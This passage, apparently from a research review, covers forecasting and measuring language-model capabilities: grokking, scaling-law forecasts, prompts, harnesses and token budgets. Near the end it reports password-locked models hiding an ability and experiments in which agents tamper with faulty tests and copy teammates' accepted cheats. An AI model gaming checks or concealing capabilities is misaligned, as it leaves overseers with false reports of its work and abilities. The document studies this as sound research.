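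Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out in detail what a grokking network had learned. They trained a one-layer network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

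The network had learned to add by rotation. It represents each number as an angle, so that 100 is 100/113 of a full turn and 50 is 50/113. Together they make one full turn plus 37/113, which points at the answer. The network does this at five different speeds, called key frequencies, at which counting up by one advances the angle by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps of 1/113 of a turn. For each possible answer c, it then combines five terms of this form:

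cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), where k is the frequency

Each term equals 1 when c is correct. One frequency isn't enough to single out the correct answer, 37, because at k = 14 the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies have equal weight, their terms add up to 5 for 37 and only about 1.4 for 45.

Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to define two progress measures. Restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the network's output, to measure how well the rotation method works alone. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and is computed on the training pairs, to measure how well the network can still do from memory.

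| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle phase, the network builds the rotation method, but its test results barely change because the memorised answers still interfere. Training includes weight decay, which steadily pushes the weights to be smaller. The rotation method can do the same job with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually removes the memorised answers, and the test score jumps only after that.

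The case shows that a sudden change in a score can follow thousands of epochs of gradual change inside a network, but it is much less useful for predicting such a change. Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies by analysing the finished network, so they couldn't have calculated either measure during the first run. They write that the measures apply only to small networks on this one task, and that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. Restricted loss works less well even on a closely related task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that for subtraction on the same kind of clock, restricted loss is much worse than the network's actual loss, because the network also relies on other frequencies.

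### Using internal changes as a warning

Researchers have since tried to predict when the jump will happen. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports 13 runs on a task of translating simple commands into actions. Twelve of them grokked, and in 11 of those an internal signal rose first. Only one run failed to grok, which is too few to show how often the signal gives false alarms. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses another internal measure, which explained about half the variation in the time left before grokking. The paper attributes the rest to differences between seeds.

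Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, ran a stricter test on induction, the ability to recognize that a sequence has occurred before and continue it the same way. Induction depends on a simpler component, an attention head that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their seeds, and set an alarm to trigger when this head had partly formed. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, and the order of the alarms almost exactly matched the order in which the models learned induction. A threshold on the training loss matched the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

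Howe then applied the rule to new runs without changing it. The rule predicted that induction would appear within a 300-step window, and it did in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. However, halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between the alarm and the appearance of induction. Howe also trained ten models that could not learn induction, using a language designed to make looking at the previous token useful for another reason. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten. A combined rule that also required early signs of induction itself gave none.

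The last result matters most for monitoring real systems. A component can form because it is useful for something else, so its appearance is a reliable warning only if the developer knows what else the ability requires. Researchers understand induction unusually well, but nobody has a comparable list of parts to watch for an ability such as planning a long software project. Howe says the method covers only named abilities with known precursors in small models.

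In Pythia and two generations of OLMo, both public series of language models, the previous-token head also formed before induction. But Howe examined only one run of each configuration, so the results can't show whether the signal predicts the timing in a particular run.

### Extending the measures to large language models

Findings about grokking don't transfer directly to large language models. Nanda's network trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, while a large language model trains on most of its text about once. The arithmetic network didn't grok when it had enough training data, or when it trained without weight decay or similar regularization. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that general text has no natural division into training and test examples for a particular task.

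*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) is the largest attempt to get around this. They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stable. Benchmark scores on related material often rose only later. Meanwhile, the routes that different texts took through the experts became more alike, and each text's route became more consistent from layer to layer. Across four subject areas, route consistency had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99 with test accuracy, while the correlation for training loss on mathematics was −0.04.

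These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, and there were at most ten data points. Li and colleagues also calculated the correlations only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so they don't show that the routes would have given any warning during the flat stretch, when a developer needs one. Muckatira and colleagues add that Li and colleagues gave each checkpoint some instruction tuning before testing it, so the delay may not come from pre-training alone.

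Muckatira and colleagues tested models of 35 to 130 million parameters on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They separated the pairs whose key phrase had appeared in the training text from those whose phrase had not. On five points of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy sooner on the pairs with familiar phrases. The researchers kept only grammar points where they could measure a delay, so the result can't show how common such delays are. Phrases that occur in the training text may also be easier, and the random splits used as a check didn't control for that.

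Other work looks for information inside ordinary checkpoints without comparing them to grokking. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes a small network that takes a model's internal state as input and predicts whether the model will solve a task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its predictions scored 0.79, against 0.58 for predictions from training loss. This method could reduce the compute needed for testing, but it doesn't predict what later checkpoints will be able to do.

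*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) comes closer to a forecast. In several model families with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, skills appeared in a fairly stable order, even when the training data differed. Tasks with similar internal representations also had similar learning curves, which let the researchers predict the curve of a combined task without testing it. A developer could use the order to check whether a model is learning skills earlier or later than expected. But the order includes only skills already identified and measured in other models, so it would not include an ability that no earlier model had.

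*Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that a model may represent a distinction internally before its output probabilities express it, so internal measures can also mislead by changing early. A rise in a continuous score can then come from a change in what the model represents or only from a change in how it converts that into output. The tests used choices between two tokens, so they don't show how long the delay might last for a complex ability.

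## Forecasts of larger models' abilities, checked against results

Internal signals give at most a short warning within one training run, but a developer deciding whether to pay for a larger model needs to know before training starts what it will be able to do. If a metric reveals those abilities, somebody should be able to use it to predict the larger model's score.

Ideally, researchers record the forecast before the large model is trained. More often, they train all the models, fit a curve to the smaller ones, and check how well it predicts the largest models' scores. Those scores then can't affect the fitted constants, but researchers who have seen all the results may still choose a formula, a set of tasks or a cutoff that happens to work.

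### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI published the best-known early forecast in its 2023 report on GPT-4, predicting the model's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which a model's code must pass automatic checks. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over the problems, fitted a power law to the results of smaller models, and extrapolated from models trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The average followed a smooth trend, though larger models did worse on some individual problems.

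Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, put the ratio at 10,000, but that figure may come from OpenAI's separate forecast of the loss. They also note that OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that it could not predict some abilities. The smaller models could already solve some HumanEval problems, so OpenAI was forecasting how much further the score would rise. Forecasting when a score will first rise above its lowest level is harder, and nobody has done it with anywhere near as little as a thousandth of the larger model's computing power.

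### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Many benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and their scores are often harder to forecast than the loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the reason by following the calculation of a score from start to finish:

1. The model gives the correct option a log-likelihood, which improves fairly predictably with computing power.
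2. The exponential of this number is the option's probability among all possible text, which may be only a few percent.
3. The tester divides that probability by the total for all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. The model gets 1 if the correct option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

The wrong options affect the result from step 3 onward. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and each of three wrong options 1%. A developer correctly forecasts that a larger model will give the correct option 6%. All three larger models in this table fit that forecast.

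| Model | Correct option | Wrong options | Correct option's share | Brier score (lower is better) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 40% | 0.48 | 1 |
| Larger, A | 6% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 67% | 0.15 | 1 |
| Larger, B | 6% | 3%, 3%, 3% | 40% | 0.48 | 1 |
| Larger, C | 6% | 7%, 1%, 1% | 40% | 0.59 | 0 |

Models B and C give the correct option the same probability and the same share, but only B gets the question right. C does worse than the small model even though it gives the correct option three times the probability that the small model does.

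Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect on five model families and twelve benchmarks by correlating the result on each question with training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at step 1. After step 3, only about 40% did, and grading the answers lowered the correlations further. Replacing the grade with the Brier score did little to restore the correlations, although three of the same researchers had recommended that score in 2023 for smoothing out jumps. A metric can therefore make a curve look smoother without making it much easier to forecast.

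These correlations describe single questions, while a developer usually wants to forecast the total score. Averaging over hundreds of questions should remove some of the noise. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that shifts between wrong options need not cancel out, because a shift changes the grade only when a wrong option overtakes the correct one or falls behind it. This is a good reason to expect some error in the total, but it does not establish its size. Other researchers have since forecast several multiple-choice totals to within 2 points. A more thorough remedy would be to forecast the probability of every wrong option on every question, which Schaeffer and colleagues left to future work. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the right option, those of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

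### Sampling until a small model succeeds

Small models often score zero on tasks with open-ended answers, so their scores can't be extrapolated to larger models. Hu, Liu and colleagues address this by asking the same questions many times rather than adding thousands of new ones. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two are correct, with a limit of around 100,000 attempts, and divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. For example, one correct answer in 5,000 attempts gives a success rate of 0.02%.

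They then assume that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls toward zero as a power law, at the same rate for every token. Adding up the losses gives a formula for the success rate P of a model with N parameters:

P = e^(−c × N^(−α))

Here c and α are positive constants that depend on the task. Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line, which is easy to extend:

log(−log P) = log c − α × log N

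To test this, the researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code mixed with general text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the largest model's performance, and report making the forecasts before training it. The amount of training text grew with model size, so the largest model took about 2.6 times as much computation as the next. They tried fitting one curve to a whole test and a separate curve to each question. For questions with too few successes, the second method also used the loss on the correct answer.

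| Task | Actual success rate | Error with one curve | Error with a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | +21% | +2.9% |
| Date questions, mixed series | 0.35% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Naming films from emoji, mixed series | 0.26% | −8.7% | +19% |

The errors are percentages of the actual rate. The paper's summary reports the 0.05% error, which is the smallest of the four; the same method was off by 19% on the film task. An ordinary test could easily have scored the model at zero on the last two tasks, so forecasting them at all is an achievement. But every actual rate was below 6%, so none of these forecasts was about a model becoming good at a task.

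Other tasks didn't follow the formula. On five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, the success rate rose faster and faster compared with the straight line. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The researchers fitted curves to these tasks afterwards but did not forecast them.

The usual explanation for a sudden rise is that a task has many steps. Hu, Liu and colleagues proved that if every step follows their formula, performance on the whole task should improve more slowly than the straight line predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits progress. They suggest that a model may instead have more than one internal method for a task, and that it eventually relies on one that improves faster with size. Their test of this idea used only 20 questions per task, and they call it superficial.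 If they are right, a developer who extrapolates from small models may be measuring a method that the large model no longer uses.

PassUntil also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where a model that knows nothing succeeds within a few guesses.

### Fine-tuning small models to bring the jump forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, worked on tasks that small models can't yet do. They found that if they trained models on examples of a task before testing them, scores began to climb in weaker models, and that more examples moved the starting point further. They measured scale by pre-training loss, as Du and colleagues had, and described each curve as flat and then rising:

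score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score at the floor, A is the steepness of the climb, and E is the loss at which the climb begins. A second formula describes how E changes with the number of training examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fitted both formulas to many fine-tuned models at once. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast where performance would begin to rise without fine-tuning.

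The researchers fitted their forecasts to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints from OpenLLaMA, an open model series, and checked them against existing models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the loss at which scores actually began to rise. All four forecasts succeeded. They also left out the later 3-billion checkpoints to measure how early they could have made each forecast. On MMLU and the GSM8K math problems, the first model to show the ability had used 4.3 and 3.9 times as much computing power, respectively, as the best model in the fit. The ratio was only 2.3 on CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one forecast between two successful ones narrowly failed.

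Snell and colleagues also forecast when a larger version of Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to improve on APPS, a hard programming benchmark. The existing models solved at most 0.16% of problems, even with 70 billion parameters. The forecast was that improvement would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Snell and colleagues couldn't check this because no larger model trained on the same data existed.

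In the APPS forecast, a difference of 0.15 in loss on the LLaMA 2 curve separates 70 billion parameters from 325 billion, so the 0.1 tolerance corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in size. The loss of smaller models falls faster as they grow, so the tolerance was stricter in the OpenLLaMA tests, and many of the errors there were well below it. Still, a developer who uses the method on a very large model can expect to learn roughly when an ability will appear, but little about how good the model will then be. The researchers also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change in the model or brings out an ability it already has. They say fine-tuning may be less effective for tasks that combine many skills, such as those of AI agents.

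### From computing power to a score

Another common approach is to fit two curves, one that predicts loss, or the log-likelihood of the correct answers, from computing power, and a second that predicts the benchmark score from that quantity. Meta used this method for Llama 3, with an S-shaped second curve. An error in the first step carries over into the second. Suppose a score rises by 1 point for every 0.01 that the loss falls. If the loss forecast is 0.03 too low, the score forecast will be 3 points too high, even if the second curve is perfect.

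Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, skipped the intermediate step. Their formula links the accuracy Q directly to the training computation C:

−log Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the accuracy so that guessing counts as 0. The formula has the same form as the one for PassUntil, but uses computation instead of model size. Suppose one model scores 30% and another with ten times the computation scores 45%. The formula then gives 59% after another tenfold increase and 70% after one more. For models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times less computation than the first, it gives 16%, 6% and 2%. The curve is S-shaped, like those that Ruan and colleagues found.

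They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and used it to forecast runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible formula with a bend had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the simple formula's lower average comes from avoiding a few large errors.

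The researchers also tried two versions of the two-step method on their own models. The average errors were 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. These averages apparently cover only the multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a two-step curve fitted the smaller models better than the formula with a bend did, but forecast the larger ones less accurately. The researchers were promoting the direct method, and the developers of the two-step methods might have tuned them better.

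These are good forecasts, but the researchers excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because those scores were too noisy. The formula therefore works only once an ability is visible. When they trained models on C4, a collection of web text, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance, and they could fit the formula to only eight benchmarks. They also tested only pre-trained models, and say that instruction tuning and later training can change the scores.

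### A count of the tasks that scale predictably

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted scores against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier paper that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow the usual formula, in which the score is a linear function of the suitably transformed loss. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend.

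They also showed that small choices can change the conclusion. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, two sets of training data looked equally good when the researchers measured loss on web text, but one looked much better when they measured it on computer code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from web text to code reversed which set looked better. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one research group's models but followed a clean trend in another's, partly because the groups offered different numbers of answer options.

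The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training data and method fixed and used only above-floor scores from twelve popular benchmarks. Lourie and colleagues' 46 tasks include many from BIG-Bench, the source of most of the reported jumps. The papers also use different formulas, and Krajewski and colleagues count an S-shaped rise as predictable, while Lourie and colleagues call it a "breakthrough" because it's hard to extrapolate from the flat part. The 39% is the share of curves with a convenient shape, whereas the 2.0 points is the size of the forecast error.

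Differences in training data can't explain everything, because Lourie and colleagues found irregular curves even when the data stayed the same. In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, they add that forecasts of task scores have the same tuning problems as the loss forecasts they are based on. Applying the direct formula to all 46 tasks would test more fairly whether it is more reliable or just had easier tasks. Until someone does that, a developer can reasonably trust a forecast for a few times the current scale on a familiar benchmark where scores are already rising, but shouldn't assume the same for a new task.

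### Proxy metrics and learned predictors

Work from 2026 mostly tries to get more information out of each small or partly trained model. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model a solution written by an expert and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still follow someone else's solution. They combine ten ways of scoring each token with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 metrics.

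In one test, Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to forecast its scores at 1.4 million steps. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, against 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from computing power. Their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten, but its worst errors were smaller than the others'. The forecast was for a later stage of the same training run, and they say it's still an open question whether the method works across model sizes.

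One study used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to forecast which of 25 training data sets would produce better models with 1 billion parameters. Its best metric ordered more than 85% of the pairs of data sets correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's computing power. This metric was the best of 80 on the data tested, so some of its success may be luck.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast scores instead of using a fixed formula. They trained it on 144 public training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network takes the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, then forecasts the remaining scores. Its average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for an S-shaped curve from loss to score. The researchers gave the curve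 the true later loss, so all of its error came from the second step of the two-step method, converting loss to a score.

The network also estimates its own uncertainty, and its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the actual scores. About nine tenths of its advantage came from the flexible method and the earlier scores, and the rest from the token probabilities. This suggests that it would have less useful information when the early scores are flat. The network also worked on 13 tasks left out of its training, but it still needed early scores on those tasks, and the researchers tested it only on classification.

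Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, improved the intermediate measure in the two-step method. They had language models write new texts about the knowledge behind a group of benchmarks, then measured the loss on those texts. An S-shaped curve related this loss to the scores of existing models from many developers, with a typical error of about 4 points. In a separate series of small models, the loss also fell steadily as computing power increased. These two relationships could be combined to forecast scores from computing power, but the main results test how well the curve fits existing models.

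Zhang and colleagues checked their boundary for the top 2% of models against later releases. On the four benchmarks where the boundary changed little, the share of newer models below it was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. They compared only models within the older models' range of computing power, so this tests whether the boundary holds over time, not whether it extends to larger models.

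### Predictions registered in advance, and tasks nobody measures

Few researchers commit to predictions before they collect the results. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* that they did so for a study of emotional support, registering hypotheses and predictions about later models. Registration prevents forecasters from changing the formula or dropping a task after they see the results.

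Even a registered forecast covers only what the forecaster chose to measure. Sampling until success requires an automatic way to check answers, fine-tuning requires examples of the task, and Patel and colleagues' metrics require expert solutions. The direct formula requires models that already score above chance. Forecasts of how often a released model will misbehave can use real conversations, but someone must first describe the misbehaviour.

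An accurate forecast of an average can miss a change in one of its parts. Huang and colleagues scored 49 models from 1 to 10 on nine qualities of a supportive conversation, using other language models as judges. Between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points, while the average of all nine fell by only 0.32. Telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised that score by 3.46 points, so the model could still hold back but didn't by default. The judges' scores agreed only weakly with people's ratings in a separate check, which makes the exact size of the drop uncertain. The researchers could see the drop because they had chosen advice-giving as one of the qualities to score before they scored any model.

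## Experiments that vary the conditions of a test

Adding a single instruction raised GPT-5's score for holding back advice without changing the model. A score therefore describes a model under particular conditions, which can include the presence of other models. Researchers can measure how much a condition affects the score by keeping the model fixed and changing only that condition.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out

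Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then asked the models for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. Each model received colour and size as numbers, so the task was to combine blue and small, which had appeared only separately in training.

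The researchers tested checkpoints from five runs. With ordinary prompts, some runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, and others failed. The researchers also tried exaggerating the colour in the prompt and adding the component for a property such as "blue" directly to the model's internal representation. Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

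Two findings suggest that these methods revealed the ability rather than supplying it. Neither method worked until about 6,000 steps into training. The researchers also took the part that interprets the prompt from a finished model and put it into earlier checkpoints, which then drew small blue circles from about the same point in training. For about 2,000 steps, then, the model could combine the properties but couldn't yet use that ability in response to an ordinary prompt.

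A test on photographs of celebrities gave a more extreme result. The model still couldn't produce women wearing hats from ordinary prompts after 2 million training steps, but it could from about 500,000 steps when the researchers changed its internal representation. Anyone using only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the model lacked the ability. Park and colleagues hypothesize that large generative models also have such hidden abilities, but their own experiments used only small models and a few easily separated properties.

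*The Elicitation Game* tests the same problem in language models that researchers had trained to hide an ability unless the user gave a password. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts brought the ability out, but steering (altering the model's internal activity) did not. On a programming task, only further training worked. Abilities that models fail to show without being trained to hide them may be easier or harder to bring out, but these experiments have the advantage that the researchers knew the ability was there.

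### How much prompts, tools and harnesses add

Prompt wording now seems to matter little on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one open model scored 74% to 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, under different prompts and randomness settings. The test has 198 questions, so the standard error is about 3 points, and chance could explain the whole range.

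A prompt that helps older models can lower a newer model's score. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compares GPT-5 with two earlier models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 5 points for each earlier model and 2 for GPT-5, which already scored 97% without it. A prompt with extra rules helped the earlier models further, but on 1,317 problems GPT-5 scored 2.4 points lower with it than with the simpler one.

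Access to tools can change scores far more. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark that tests judgements about scientific work, accuracy on one family of tasks rose from near zero to about two-thirds when models could use tools to search a fixed set of documents. The documents didn't contain the answers, so the models had to gather evidence and reason from it.

According to Epoch AI, changing only the harness (also called a scaffold) around a model moves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three harnesses on questions that require web searches and file reading. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst harness was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but among the Anthropic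 models, the strongest gained the most on these questions.

The 28-point gap leaves out runs that a software defect had spoiled, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest harness also had a different set of tools, so Starace wasn't comparing the control loops alone.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither of these commercial coding products beat METR's own general-purpose harnesses by a statistically significant margin, though many people had expected them to. The products are designed for a human user to check in, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user.

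Time limits may explain part of this disagreement. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Under the default time limit, OpenAI's models did much better in Codex than in a standard harness. Most of the gap disappeared when the agents had more time, so Codex had mainly made them faster. METR gave its agents 8 million or 16 million tokens, so a faster harness may have helped them less.

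The computer that runs a test can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same harness and tasks but different limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strictly enforced ones. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, agents could use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software libraries.

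Recent evidence on how much further training adds for an ordinary model is more limited. PulseAugur's *METR measures post-training enhancements on GPT-4, finding significant capability gains* summarises an older experiment in which OpenAI's later training raised agents' scores by 26 points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's changes to prompts and tools added less, and the gain was not statistically significant. An outside tester who can only change the prompt may therefore miss a large part of the performance a developer could get from the same base model.

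### More computing time per answer

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured what happens when models can use many more tokens on each task. They gave six models the same simple harness and raised the token limits on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, tokens | Raised limit, tokens | Average gain, points |
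|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual token limits were already high. That does not explain HealthBench, where scores barely moved even with 625 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

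A token limit affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One simulated cyberattack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test limited to 10 million tokens would have shown no sign that any model could complete it.

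The token limit can also change how fast models appear to improve. For the best models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to 14. Across models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A low limit can therefore make an ability seem to appear later and grow more slowly than it does.

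More tokens don't always improve results. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times its original token budget in Claude Code, the time horizon barely changed. Testing whether more tokens help can also be expensive. Many coding benchmarks spend at most $1 to $10 per task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). On MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code, a single run on one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days.

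### What a low score rules out

A low score sets a limit on a model's ability only for the conditions that the testers tried. Write s(c) for the model's true success rate under conditions c. Testers who try conditions c₁ to c_k learn at most the highest of those rates, and

max[s(c₁), …, s(c_k)] ≤ max over all possible c of s(c)

A model's actual capability could be much greater than its measured performance, but the measurement is still useful. If several skilled teams have tried to elicit an ability with good tools, further training and large budgets, and all have failed, an ordinary user is unlikely to discover it soon. A single failed attempt with a default prompt provides little such reassurance.

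It is useful to check whether a score has stopped rising as the test budget grows, but a score that levels off with one kind of budget can still rise with another. On HealthBench, allowing more tokens than the usual limit added almost nothing, while letting a model submit several answers raised the share of attempts that reached the passing mark by 14 points. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

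Generous conditions can also make a model look more useful than it is. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any one of up to 999 submissions was right, and in half the attempts they told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A person with an unsolved problem has no answer key and may not know which of a model's many answers to trust. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The right amount of effort therefore depends on whether the test is meant to show a safety tester what a determined, well-funded attacker could achieve or a buyer what to expect on a normal working day.

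### Agents that see a teammate cheat

Most tests give a task to one agent working alone, though developers increasingly use agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether the presence of other agents changes behaviour. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

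The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade them to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, but it could honestly submit correct code or stop and report the problem. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone.

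Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of one another's submissions. In the first round the file was empty, yet 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a statement in the team instructions that the system labels code "accepted" if it passes the visible tests. Of the 68 agents who worked alone and read that statement, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 who had an empty team file but not the statement. A developer might write such a statement without thinking of it as a test condition.

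Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the teammates' choices determined who saw a cheat, and agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others. A later experiment avoided this difficulty by planting the cheats.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
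|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, but Luna starts at 44% rather than 7%, presumably because these agents had read the sentence about acceptance. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

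Agents may copy a cheat because its acceptance looks like permission, or because it shows them the only code that passes. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. So rejecting a cheat but leaving it in the file only partly prevents cheating.

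Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if it was labeled "accepted". An accepted cheat could also influence later work in the same conversation. Among agents who had seen one, 70% cheated on a second problem whose file was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty.

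### Teams that check less

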